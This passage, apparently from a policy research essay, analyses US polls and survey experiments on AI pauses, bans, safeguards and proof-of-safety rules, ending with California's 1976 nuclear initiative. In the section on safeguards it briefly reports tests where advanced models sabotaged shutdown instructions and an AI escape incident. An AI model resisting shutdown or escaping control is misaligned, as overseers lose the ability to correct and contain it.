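Public First found the widest gap, and its two policies also differed the most. A ban on all new AI research would stop work on medical scans and spam filters as well as superhuman systems, so, unsurprisingly, twice as many people called it a bad idea as a good one.

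The AI Policy Institute's two questions are the closest in 2023 to a comparison of proof-first and pause framings. Undecided people don't explain the 16-point gap in support, which widens to about 20 points without them (86% for proof first, 66% for a pause). But respondents read brief arguments before the question about proving safety. The safety rule also applied only to release, so voters who preferred it may have been choosing the less restrictive policy.

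In the 2026 survey, both statements had the same format and concerned what must happen before development, but the prohibition got 8 points less support than the review. It also had the lowest agreement of the seven statements about keeping humans in charge, and 24% weren't sure about it. Agreement with each of the seven was probably inflated, because respondents had just worked through six pairs of opposing statements about AI, with most choosing the more cautious side each time, and because agreeing with any of the seven meant wanting more control over AI. That would raise support for both the review and the prohibition, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

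The gap was widest, at 16 to 26 points, in the surveys that asked about a pause or ban with no safety condition. It was 8 points when the prohibition would end once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, and in the institute's 2025 survey the hybrid pause had as much support as "never" and "only once safe" combined for superhuman AI. This pattern fits the idea that people object less to stopping than to stopping without a stated reason and end condition, but it could also have other causes. The wide gaps all come from 2023, and the narrow ones from surveys in 2025 and 2026 that a single campaigning organisation paid for. The later questions were also about superintelligence or advanced AI of a kind that few people use today, while a pause on "AI research" in 2023 might have sounded like a threat to useful products.

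## Forced choices between a ban, required safeguards and no regulation

People who rate policies one at a time can support several of them, as many did in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute instead asked 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels to choose between two policies at a time, with a "not sure" option. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact questions and a margin of error of 4.2 points. A simple random sample of 1,007 people would have a margin of 3.1 points, so after weighting the survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 540 people.

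### Four results from the same voters

In three of the questions, respondents chose between two of the same three policies. Under "no regulation", AI models would face no rules, and people who used a model illegally would bear all the responsibility for doing so. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than today's, until research had proved that they would be safe. Required safeguards, which the questions call "regulatory guardrails", would make companies adopt safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models, with guardrails against extreme risks such as a model helping someone make bioweapons or evading human control.

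In a fourth question, respondents could agree or disagree that AI companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control them.

| Question | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until companies can demonstrate control: agree / disagree | 82% / 8% | 84% / 8% | 83% / 8% | 79% / 7% |
| Ban / no regulation | 63% / 17% | 73% / 11% | 56% / 24% | 60% / 17% |
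| Ban / required safeguards | 21% / 66% | 26% / 64% | 18% / 69% | 19% / 66% |
| Required safeguards / no regulation | 78% / 8% | 82% / 7% | 77% / 9% | 74% / 8% |

The remaining voters weren't sure. Nearly the whole sample answered all four questions, according to the crosstabs from the AI Policy Institute (2026), so at least 48% of voters must have both agreed that companies should wait for proof of control and preferred safeguards to a ban (82 + 66 − 100).

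Those views are consistent with each other. The ban covers anything more powerful than what exists, so it would stop the next ordinary upgrade of today's chatbots. A voter could want companies to keep improving their models under safeguards and to stop only when they approach superhuman AI.

Democrats and Republicans were 1 point apart on waiting for proof of control but 17 points apart when choosing between the ban and no regulation. For groups this small, the margin of error on a difference between the parties is about 9 points, so the 17-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The 8-point gap on the choice between the ban and safeguards could be due to chance.

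### What separates 82% from 21%

The ban is a hybrid wording, because it would end once research proved the new systems safe. Both the 82% statement and the ban therefore make building an AI system conditional on some kind of proof, yet their support differed by 61 points. At least five things changed between the two questions:

| | Statement with 82% agreement | Ban with 21% support |
|---|---|---|
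| Systems covered | Smarter than humans | More powerful than any that exist |
| Wording of the rule | Companies "should not build" them | A "ban" that makes building them "illegal" |
| Release condition | Companies demonstrate control | Research proves safety |
| Answer format | Agree or disagree | Choose one of two policies |
| Rival policy | None | Required safeguards |

Support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was required safeguards. Little else differed between the two questions except the order of the options and a few words, so the change of alternative accounts for roughly 42 points of the 61-point difference between 82% and 21%. The other 19 points, from 82% to 63%, came with simultaneous changes in the systems covered, the wording of the rule, the release condition and the answer format. Past research on acquiescence, the tendency to agree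 with statements, suggests that the format alone could account for 10 to 14 points. That would leave 5 to 9 points for everything else, but the estimate comes from other studies and can't be confirmed from this survey.

The institute's report on the survey mentions split-sample experiments. But almost everyone answered the same version of these four questions, so the survey can't separate the effects of the five changes.

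Respondents haven't been offered the same safeguards and a rule that superhuman AI must wait for proof of control as alternatives, so it's unknown which would get more support. That would be the most useful question to add. If support for the proof-first rule fell by two-thirds, as support for the ban did, it would be about 27%. It might be much higher, because the rule covers only superhuman AI and doesn't use the word "ban".

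The party results may help explain the 19-point drop. Among Republicans, 83% supported the proof-first statement and 56% supported the ban over no regulation, a fall of 27 points. Among Democrats, support fell by only 11 points, from 84% to 73%. There is no obvious reason why a change of answer format would affect Republicans so much more. A law that makes something illegal could well do so, since many Republicans dislike government regulation and the proof-first statement doesn't mention government. This suggests that the legal prohibition reduced support, at least among Republicans, though they may also have cared more than Democrats about keeping ordinary AI development going.

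There are other reasons to think that 82% is near the top of the range for a proof-first rule. In the published order, the statement comes right after one saying that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should address it. 84% agreed with that earlier statement, and agreeing with it makes it slightly awkward to reject the proof-first one. The survey also asked about three kinds of testing or review before release, and gave arguments for and against each. Support for those was between 59% and 71%, even though testing a finished product restricts companies less than forbidding them to build it. Much of the difference is probably because respondents were given arguments against testing, such as slower innovation and too much government control, but none against the proof-first statement.

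Acquiescence can't explain all of the 82% agreement, though. It is usually strongest among people with less education, but 85% of graduates agreed with the statement, compared with 81% of everyone else. The September 2026 AP-NORC poll also avoided the agree/disagree format, and the Los Angeles Times reports that about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That result supports the statement's goal, but it doesn't establish that as many people would make companies wait, because a person can think control is very important and expect companies to manage it while they build AI.

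### Whether voters want a ban or just some rules

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63% who chose a ban over no regulation as a "refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". The evidence mostly supports this. At least 29% of all voters chose the ban over no regulation and then chose safeguards over the ban. If everyone who preferred the ban to safeguards also preferred it to no regulation, that share could be as high as 42%, or two-thirds of those who first chose the ban.

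The share of undecided voters fits the same interpretation. When the only options were a ban and no regulation, 19% weren't sure, compared with 13% or 14% when safeguards were an option. Some of the 19% probably wanted something that wasn't offered.

Support for no regulation also fell when the alternative was safeguards instead of a ban, from 17% to 8%. It kept just under half of its supporters, while the ban kept a third. If voters had been able to choose among all three policies and had answered consistently, roughly 21% would have chosen the ban, 8% no regulation, and most of the rest safeguards. The ban's lead over no regulation would have shrunk from nearly four to one to a little under three to one.

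Other pollsters also found that few people choose a halt when offered something milder. Only 30% chose a pause in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, which also offered a slowdown. A CBS News poll that month found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States needed AI to compete and had to develop it faster than China, and expected it to bring medical and scientific breakthroughs. Voters with those views have reasons to prefer safeguards to a ban, however either option is worded.

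The case for the institute's interpretation is weaker because "no regulation" was an unusually unattractive option. Besides leaving AI companies alone, it placed all the blame for illegal activity on users rather than on the company that made the model. Some voters may have chosen the ban mainly because they objected to freeing companies from blame. A fairer test would have offered existing law, under which courts can still hold a company responsible for some of the harm its product does.

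The institute also says that its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached". That is true of several questions in the survey, but not of the three about the ban, safeguards and no regulation. The safeguards option named two dangers it would prevent and no drawbacks, while the ban option named no dangers. Voters worried about bioweapons could see at once how safeguards would help, but had to work out for themselves why a ban might.

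The institute has an interest in which option wins. Its sister organisation, the AI Policy Network, campaigns for federal AI legislation, and the network's Mark Beall said of an earlier poll that powerful AI "requires safeguards". People who favour one of the three policies therefore wrote the descriptions of all three, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

Even if the institute is right about what voters prefer, their second choice still matters, because they may face something much closer to a choice between a ban and no regulation if Congress fails to agree on safeguards. Given only those two options, voters chose the ban by almost four to one, and most Republicans chose it too. That 63% is a better measure of how many voters would tolerate a ban than the 21% who preferred one when safeguards were also an option.

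The two questions also divide people differently. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of both graduates and non-graduates chose the ban. When the alternative was required safeguards, 13% of graduates and 25% of non-graduates chose it. Women were more likely than men to prefer a ban to no regulation (68% compared with 58%), but 21% of each preferred it to safeguards. So a group that favors a ban more than others do in one poll may not in another, because the polls offered different alternatives.

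### Safeguards that nobody could meet

The 66% for safeguards can be interpreted in almost the opposite way. The safeguards option would require the most advanced models to include guardrails against extreme risks, including AI evading human control. If nobody knows how to prevent a superhuman system from doing that, no company could lawfully build one. The 66% would then have chosen a rule that, without using the word "ban", stops the same work as the 82% statement.

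This argument is easier to make because the institute's own report says that researchers have treated reliable shutdown as an open problem since before the current generation of AI systems. The report also cites tests in which advanced models sabotaged instructions to shut down. A strict regulator could therefore reject even some systems that companies already have, and could have cited OpenAI's escape incident later that summer as an example.

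But the option's wording also allows a much weaker rule. It calls for companies to "address" extreme risks but doesn't specify who would judge whether they had succeeded, or what would happen to a model that failed. A company could install monitoring software, call it a guardrail and continue development. Most voters probably pictured something like this, since the option seems to describe supervised development and only the ban explicitly involved stopping.

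An earlier version of the question, from January 2025, offered stricter safeguards, under which a company could release a model only after a government board had certified that it had properly accounted for extreme risks. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025) reports that these safeguards beat the ban by 58% to 20%. In June 2026, without the certification board, safeguards won by 66% to 21%. Among people who chose one of the two, the ban got 26% in the first survey and 24% in the second. Removing the strictest part of the safeguards hardly changed this split, which suggests that voters may not pay close attention to such details.

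That is a reason to doubt that the 66% wanted what amounts to a halt. If voters had been judging each policy by how much work it would stop, the version with a certification board should have gained noticeable support among people tempted by a ban, or lost it among people who wanted AI development to continue. This evidence is only suggestive, because those two effects could have cancelled out and the samples differed.

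The January 2025 question is also the closest the institute has come to comparing a proof-first rule with a ban. Certification before release resembles the approval rules that get around 80% support when pollsters ask about them alone. It beat a conditional ban on building by almost three to one in this question, which described both policies in similar detail and in the same format. This is good evidence that people prefer a check before release to a halt in development. The question doesn't measure support for requiring proof before building, because the board could stop a company from selling a model but not from training it.

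### The same pattern with data centres

The June 2026 survey asked a parallel set of questions about local data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI. The option of allowing no new data centres in the voter's community had exactly the same wording each time:

| Choice | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new data centres / data centres with no AI rules | 57% / 21% | 63% / 19% | 49% / 30% | 59% / 14% |
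| No new data centres / data centres with safeguards | 38% / 47% | 44% / 44% | 29% / 54% | 41% / 42% |
| Data centres with safeguards / with no AI rules | 73% / 6% | 72% / 8% | 76% / 6% | 71% / 5% |

Support for keeping data centres out fell by 19 points when voters could choose safeguards instead, and by 18 to 20 points within each party. This suggests that people judge a prohibition against the available alternatives. The evidence is slightly stronger than that from the AI questions because the wording didn't change.

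The prohibition on data centres kept two-thirds of its supporters, though, while the ban on more powerful AI kept only a third. A plausible reason is that the safeguards addressed less of what people disliked about data centres. They covered AI safety, security, transparency and help for workers who lose their jobs, but they wouldn't make a data centre quieter or reduce its use of electricity. Someone who objected to the building itself therefore had no reason to change sides. The safeguards did promise to deal with the dangers that might lead someone to want a ban on more powerful AI.

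The wording may also have contributed to the difference. The data-centre option was labelled "Do not allow data centers", while the AI option used "Ban" and "illegal", and people usually find it easier to refuse permission for something than to forbid it. The survey can't show how much the wording mattered, because local data centres and future AI systems differ in many other ways.

### Earlier rounds and the rise to 63%

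The AI Policy Institute asked people about the same three policies in at least two earlier surveys. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported one from January 2025, which the institute ran for Transformer. The institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026) covers a larger one from January 2026.

| Fieldwork | Sample | Ban / no regulation | Ban / safeguards | Safeguards / no regulation |
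|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 1,228 Americans | 48% / 18% | 20% / 58% | 73% / 7% |
| January 2026 | 2,830 likely voters in ten House districts | 62% / 20% | 22% / 64% | 81% / 8% |
| June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 63% / 17% | 21% / 66% | 78% / 8% |

Transformer reported that the public would "rather ban AI development than have no regulation at all". This overstates the result, since the ban covered only systems larger than today's and only 48% chose it, less than half. The article also left out the next question, in which respondents strongly favored safety mandates over the ban.

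Support for the ban over no regulation seems to have risen by 15 points in 17 months, but most of that rise may not be a change of opinion, because the share of people who weren't sure fell from 34% to 19%. Among those who chose one of the two policies, support for the ban was 73% in January 2025, 76% in January 2026 and 79% in June 2026, an overall increase of 6 points with a margin of error of roughly 5.

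The fall in undecided answers could easily have come from a different kind of sample. The 2026 surveys covered likely voters, and the institute gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks. The "not sure" share also fell, from 21% to 12%, on a question about whether AI policy should put security or innovation first, so the fall on the ban question doesn't necessarily mean that people made up their minds about a ban.

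The wording of the questions also changed, with the ban applying to "larger" AI systems in 2025 and "more powerful" ones in 2026. More importantly, the institute changed the order. In the 2025 toplines, the choice between a ban and no regulation comes first. In both 2026 surveys, it comes right after the choice between safeguards and no regulation. If people saw the questions in that order, most of them had just rejected no regulation when they were asked to choose between it and a ban, and they may have rejected it again to be consistent. This could have raised support for the ban without anyone coming to favor it more.

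The January 2026 poll used almost the same wording as the June one, but its sample wasn't national. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reports that the respondents came from ten toss-up House districts, including seats in Iowa, Arizona and New York. The similar results, 62% and 63%, therefore can't show that national opinion was stable in the first half of 2026. The same release describes a February survey of voters in eight states, including Georgia and Alaska, who preferred safeguards to no regulation by 81% to 6%, so that preference, at least, doesn't depend much on where the institute polls.

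The rise to 63% is therefore weak evidence of growing support for a ban. The share who preferred a ban to safeguards is more informative. It should have grown if more people had come to see a halt as the only adequate answer to AI, but it barely changed (20%, 22% and 21%).

The total was stable, but support within each party may have shifted. In January 2025, 25% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats preferred a ban to safeguards. By June 2026, 18% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats did. When the choice was between a ban and no regulation, the gap between the parties grew from 1 point to 17. The first survey took place during the week Donald Trump returned to office, and he has since opposed slowing AI down, so Republican voters may have followed him. The January 2026 survey had a similar party gap of 13 points, which makes it less likely that the June result was a fluke.

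### Earlier questions about caution and speed

In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute offered 1,481 voters four approaches, from pausing the technology as a whole to letting companies develop it freely. *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports that 80% preferred safety mandates with government certification and 24% preferred self-regulation. The institute said the question "forced voters to choose", but these two figures add up to 104%, so some people must have accepted more than one approach. The 80% therefore measures how many found mandates acceptable, and it can't be compared with the later results from questions with only two options. The announcement doesn't give the share who preferred a pause.

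Later that month the institute asked 1,040 Americans about the race with other countries. TIME reports that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to going as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use, which would limit products but let research continue.

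Another question in that survey included an option closer to a halt. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted it to build such a system as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. However, the first option specified "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements" as the means of prevention, so voters could have chosen it because they wanted nobody to have powerful AI or just because they supported testing.

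Daniel Colson, the institute's executive director, told TIME that people did not see stopping AI development "as an option" and overwhelmingly wanted a third way, with guardrails. In the institute's January 2025 survey, far more people chose a ban than chose no regulation, which complicates his first claim. Results in every round since have supported his second claim, that people overwhelmingly want a third way.

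The best independent check is the Fox News poll of December 2025, in which 8 in 10 registered voters chose careful development over speed. Balara reports that a Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran the poll together. The firms drew the 1,001 respondents at random from a national voter file, which gives a much better sample than an opt-in panel can, and interviewed most of them by phone.

The Fox question did not require anyone to stop building anything, even though its 8 in 10 is close to the institute's 82%. It is much more like the choice between safeguards and no regulation, where the two organisations got similar results. About 1 in 10 of Fox's voters thought nobody should regulate AI, and 8% of the institute's respondents chose no regulation. Fox found that 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, while 24% in the institute's survey preferred safety standards led by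 companies. The institute's use of opt-in panels therefore doesn't seem to have badly distorted its estimate of how many people want AI companies left to themselves.

The two samples show opposite age patterns, however. Fox found voters under 30 more likely to favour a careful approach than voters aged 65 and over, and AP-NORC also found more concern among younger adults. In the institute's survey, 91% of voters aged 65 and over wanted companies to wait for proof of control, compared with 76% of those under 35. Fox's question mentioned competition with China, which may have led more older voters to favour speed. The young people who join opt-in panels may also be untypical of their age group, in which case the institute's national figures for a proof-first rule could be a little too low.

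## Randomised experiments on wording and messages

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey found 82% support for waiting until companies can demonstrate control and 21% support for a ban. The institute didn't assign the wording at random, so the survey can't show how much of the gap was due to wording. A few researchers have randomised wording in surveys about AI, but mostly to test arguments and messages rather than the name of a policy.

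### YouGov's three versions of the pause question

The best-known of these experiments came days after YouGov's poll of 3 April 2023, which found 69% support for a six-month pause. Critics complained that the poll's question cited only supporters of the pause. YouGov then ran a new survey of 1,000 adult citizens and randomly gave each person one of three versions of the question. Each version ended by asking whether people would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development".

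| Version | What respondents read first | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | 57% | 22% |
| Supporters' case | More than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, fearing "profound risks" | 61% | 19% |
| Both sides | The same, plus critics who said the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research | 60% | 20% |

Rethink Priorities puts the lowest of the three support figures at 58%, probably because of rounding. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, "at least for the wording tested". That conclusion is fair, but only about 333 people saw each version, so the margin of error for the difference between two versions is about 7 percentage points, which is larger than any of the observed differences.

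The experiment also can't show whether a proof-first question would get more support than a pause question, because YouGov varied only the arguments about the policy. Every version included the word "pause", the six-month limit and the vague phrase "some kinds of AI development". The arguments were also a little unevenly matched, since the critics were anonymous and their view came after that of more than 1,000 technology leaders.

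More surprisingly, support for the second version was 8 points lower than on 3 April, although the question was word for word the same. That drop is twice the largest gap between the three versions and too big to attribute to chance (the margin of error for this comparison is about 5 points). A few days had passed since the pause letter made the news, and the new sample left out non-citizens. Respondents were also now asked about nine ways humanity might end before they reached the pause question. This may have lowered support, rather than raising it as one might expect, by making AI look less alarming next to nuclear weapons, which worried 66% of respondents, compared with 46% for AI.

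Like the 15-point gap between Monmouth's and Rethink Priorities' results on FDA-style regulation, this gap is a reason not to assume too quickly that wording explains the difference between separate polls.

### Articles about AI's benefits and risks

Longer messages can move opinion more than YouGov's few lines did. In May 2024, researchers randomly assigned about 3,000 American adults to read a roughly 400-word mock news article about AI's benefits, a parallel article about its risks, or only a short definition of AI. Everyone then answered the same questions on scales from 1 to 7.

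| Outcome | Effect of the benefits article | Effect of the risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Support for further AI development | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear effect | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all future problems before "releasing more AI applications" | No clear effect | +0.31 |

The last outcome is close to a proof-first rule for releases. The risks article reduced support for AI development more than twice as much as it increased agreement with this outcome, and the benefits article didn't noticeably reduce that agreement. Support for proof-first rules may therefore be more stable than people's general attitude to AI development. But the increase may also have been small because most people already agreed strongly before reading anything, leaving few of them room to move further up the scale.

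This experiment included no question about a pause. The closest measure was opposition to "further development", but someone can dislike how AI is developing without wanting a law to stop it.

There are two other reasons to be cautious about the results. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, while the comparison group had no article to skip. The people left in the article groups may have been more patient or more interested in AI, which partly undoes the random assignment. The published results also give exactly the same two effects, 0.24 and 0.67, for a separate question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

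Poll questions usually have an introduction of a sentence or two, and messages that short seem to change opinions much less. When Bingaman and colleagues tested single sentences with pictures in 2021, 59% supported developing AI after a positive message and 55% after a negative one, compared with 58% who saw neither.

Positive messages about AI can reduce support for regulating it. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's environmental impact lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. The 2024 article on AI's benefits had no such effect. Perhaps messages reduce support for regulation only when they address a specific complaint about AI, such as its energy use. Such messages could lower support for both a pause and a proof-first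 rule, but neither experiment shows which would lose more.

### Which dangers people act on

A campaign for either policy has to choose which danger to talk about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or something comparable).

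The experiment used maximum difference scaling to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total, so the ranking is fairly precise.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst overall. According to the abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme also had only three messages, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst almost equally often.

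These scores are relative, which limits what they imply for policy. The message that ranks last can still persuade many people. In the Future of Life Institute's survey a few weeks earlier, 66% called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. People can accept a reason that a pollster presents without feeling moved to write to Congress about it.

The experiment also did not ask about support for any policy. I suspect the ranking helps a broad pause slightly more than a proof-first rule on superhuman AI. A worker who fears losing a job to AI gains something from a pause on AI development, but may gain nothing from proof that developers can control the system that takes that job. Worries about children could help either policy, because many people already count harm to children as a safety problem.

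### Support for a moratorium before and after media coverage

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of existential risks, asked 300 Americans whether they supported a pause of at least six months on training AI systems more capable than GPT-4. It then showed them one of several news items and asked again. The items included a CNN interview with Stuart Russell and a Time article that called for shutting down AI development.

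| Question | "Yes" before | "Yes" after | "Yes" or "maybe" before | "Yes" or "maybe" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should laboratories pause? | 24% | 39% | 61% | 73% |
| Should the government impose a moratorium if they don't pause quickly? | 22% | 35% | 56% | 69% |

In the study, support for a government moratorium also rose from 70% to 80%, but these figures cover only people who wanted laboratories to pause.

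The organisation describes no comparison group that answered twice without seeing any coverage, so this was not a randomised test of the coverage. Some participants may have changed their answers because they could tell what the study was about. Each group had only 50 people, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points on a single percentage, so the drop in "yes" answers after one Fox News item means little. A reader also pointed out that people on Prolific, the platform the organisation used, lean liberal and are unusually well educated.

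The starting figures are more useful than the changes. Only 24% gave a plain "yes" to a pause by laboratories, in the same month that YouGov found at least 57% support. The samples and answer options differed, and 37% in this study chose "maybe", so much of the early support for a pause was probably tentative. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (2026) says its past studies found that people aware of the risk "often support" measures such as a government-mandated pause. That summary is generous if this study is one of them, since only 35% said "yes" to a moratorium even after the coverage.

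The participants also made little distinction between laboratories stopping voluntarily and the government stopping them. The difference was 2 points before the coverage and 4 points after it. If better samples gave the same result, pollsters could worry less about whether a pause question mentions the government.

### Two experiments closer to the question

In early 2025, Rethink Priorities used a large American survey to test how adding a comparison to a statement about AI affects agreement with it (Elsey and Moss, 2025, *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*). Half of 2,818 people read a statement of concern about biased algorithms and violations of privacy, and the other half read a version that put these problems ahead of more speculative dangers. On a scale from −3 to +3, average agreement was 1.4 for the simple statement and 1.0 for the comparison.

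Elsey and Moss think the public worries about both kinds of harm and doesn't want to rank them. The result suggests that polls on halting AI could mislead if a single question combines a policy with a criticism of its rival. For example, if a pollster asked whether companies should prove safety "instead of" pausing, some people who wanted both would probably disagree.

The other experiment concerns a premise that polls on superhuman AI almost never mention, that nobody can yet show such a system is safe. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), people imagined working at a technology company and believing that its most advanced AI model had come to have experiences of its own. They then rated their support for the project. Support was 54% among AI researchers who read nothing about safeguards and 22% among those assigned to a version in which there were no safeguards.

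With about 180 researchers in each group, the 32-point difference has a margin of error of around 10 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The most likely explanation is that many people assume a project has safeguards unless someone tells them otherwise.

This is only an analogy, because the project involved an AI with feelings, which raises different worries from one that escapes human control, and the figures come from researchers rather than the general public. Still, it suggests that adding "nobody currently knows how to do this" to a proof-first question could change the answers a great deal. I can't predict in which direction, because the added words would make superhuman AI sound more dangerous but would also reveal that the wait might last for decades.

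### No direct test of the two framings

A direct test would randomly assign people to a question worded with either "until proven safe" or "pause" or "ban", with every version covering the same AI systems. A short search found no such test, though a campaign group could well have run one and kept the results private.

The nearest claim comes from the AI Policy Institute, which says it ran split-sample experiments in June 2026 and found majorities for federal oversight in all eight of its framings, from 59% to 78%. But the eight questions are about different rules, and none compares a pause or a ban with a proof-first rule. The institute's toplines give the number of respondents when only some people were asked a question, and they give no such number for at least seven of the eight, which suggests that those questions went to everyone. The range therefore doesn't measure the effect of wording.

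### How many people a direct test needs

Part of the reason may be cost. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people is too small to find a modest effect of wording. The chance that an experiment detects a gap of a given size, if the gap is real, is called its power. Researchers usually aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% risk of announcing a gap that doesn't exist. If the true shares supporting the two versions are p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

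n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Suppose 65% support a pause and 70% support waiting for proof. Then the top of the fraction is 0.2275 + 0.21 = 0.4375, the bottom is 0.05² = 0.0025, and the answer is about 1,370 people in each group. To tell 60% from 70%, about 350 per group are enough. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample.

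Weighting increases these numbers by a factor called the design effect, which is how much larger a weighted sample has to be to match the precision of a simple random sample. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania reports a design effect of 1.67 for its summer 2026 poll of 1,320 adults on AI. The AI Policy Institute's margin of error in June implies a design effect of about 1.85.

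| True support in the two groups | People per group, unweighted | With a design effect of 1.67 | With a design effect of 1.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% and 70% | 1,370 | 2,290 | 2,540 |
| 60% and 70% | 350 | 590 | 650 |

Random assignment makes the groups in an experiment alike on average, so researchers can analyse the results without survey weights. An unweighted result describes the people who took part, who may react to wording differently from the public as a whole.

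By this standard, YouGov's groups in 2023 were big enough to detect a gap of about 11 points. Splitting the AI Policy Institute's sample in half would make it possible to detect a gap of about 8 points, before weighting. Elsey and Moss had around 1,400 people for each version of their statement, so some surveys are already large enough to test for a 5-point gap.

### Separating the label, the condition and the scope

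Two groups would be enough to show whether "wait until it is safe" gets more support than "pause", but they wouldn't show why. The label, the release condition and the systems covered can each affect the answer, so an experiment has to vary all three independently. Six groups could read these sentences and say whether they support or oppose the policy:

| Label | No proof condition | Proof condition |
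|---|---|---|
| Wait | The law should make companies wait before building superhuman AI | The law should make companies wait to build superhuman AI until they can show that it is safe |
| Pause | The law should make companies pause work on building superhuman AI | The law should make companies pause work on building superhuman AI until they can show that it is safe |
| Ban | The law should ban companies from building superhuman AI | The law should ban companies from building superhuman AI until they can show that it is safe |

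Another six groups would read the same sentences with "AI more powerful than any that exists today" in place of "superhuman AI". Every version is about building AI rather than releasing it, and mentions the law so that people who dislike government have the same reason to object to each one. The question should come first in the survey so that nothing earlier influences the answers.

Each person in the twelve groups counts towards all three comparisons. With 343 people per group, or about 4,100 in total, the four "wait" groups together contain roughly 1,370 people, as do the four "pause" groups. That is enough to detect a 5-point effect of the label. The comparisons of conditions and of systems have about 2,060 people on each side. With Annenberg's design effect, the total needed would rise to around 6,900.

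Most existing polls in effect compare "wait until they can show that it is safe" with "pause" and no condition. In this design, each of those versions has 343 people, which is just about enough to detect a 10-point gap. If a gap appeared between these two versions but disappeared when both included the proof condition, the missing condition would explain it better than the word "pause". Showing that the condition raises support for one label by 5 points more than for another would take about four times as many people.

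The researchers should also name their main comparison in advance, because testing all three pairs of labels could raise the risk of a false positive from 5% to as much as 15%.

A cheaper design would ask each person to judge several policies. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents saw two proposals for regulating AI side by side, chose one and then rated their support for each. The proposals could differ in their purpose, in who wrote the rules and in whether the rules were national or international. A conjoint experiment on a halt to AI development would collect a choice and two ratings for every pair, so it could also measure how much the answer format affects the results. Its weakness is that people who see "pause" next to "wait until safe" may notice how similar they are, whereas an ordinary poll would ask about only one.

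Either design could end with a question about how long people expect the halt to last, to check whether those who read "until they can show that it is safe" had the same policy in mind as those who read "ban".

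## Support in campaigns and ballots, where opponents answer

Pollsters choose how to describe a policy, but in a campaign its opponents describe it too, and they may have more money than its supporters. Votes on nuclear technology offer a precedent for both policies. In 1976 Californians rejected, by two to one, a rule that demanded proof of safety. In 1982 most of the states that voted on a nuclear weapons freeze approved it. AI polls usually show the opposite pattern, with more support for requiring proof than for a pause.

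### California's Proposition 15

Proposition 15 was an initiative, meaning a proposed law that citizens put on the ballot by petition. Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976) and the official guide for voters, the California Secretary of State's *California Voters Pamphlet* (1976), set out its terms:

1. By June 1977, nuclear plants had to cut their output to 60% of the licensed level unless victims of an accident could get full compensation. Federal law then capped damages at $560 million.
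2. By June 1979, two-thirds of each house of the legislature had to find it reasonable to expect proof, within two years, that safety systems worked and that waste could be stored safely. Otherwise nobody could build new plants, and existing ones would have to run at 60%.
3. By June 1981, the legislature had to confirm that both things had been shown. Otherwise existing plants would lose another 10% of their output each year until they closed in 1987.

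This was far more detailed than any poll question about AI. It specified who would judge whether the condition was met, required tests of similar systems "in actual operation", and set out what would happen if nobody met it.

Supporters described it as a safety measure. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote that it would make the industry "prove the claimed safety" of its emergency and waste systems (Nader, in *A Down-Home Review of Power*). In the pamphlet, supporters promised it wouldn't shut down any plants unless the industry "cannot do its job safely".

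Opponents replied that the measure was a shutdown under another name, because its conditions were "impossible to meet". Congress had just voted to extend the cap on damages for ten years, and the two-thirds rule let 14 of the state's 120 legislators block approval. Opponents said a shutdown would cost consumers $2 billion, make the air dirtier and increase dependence on foreign oil.

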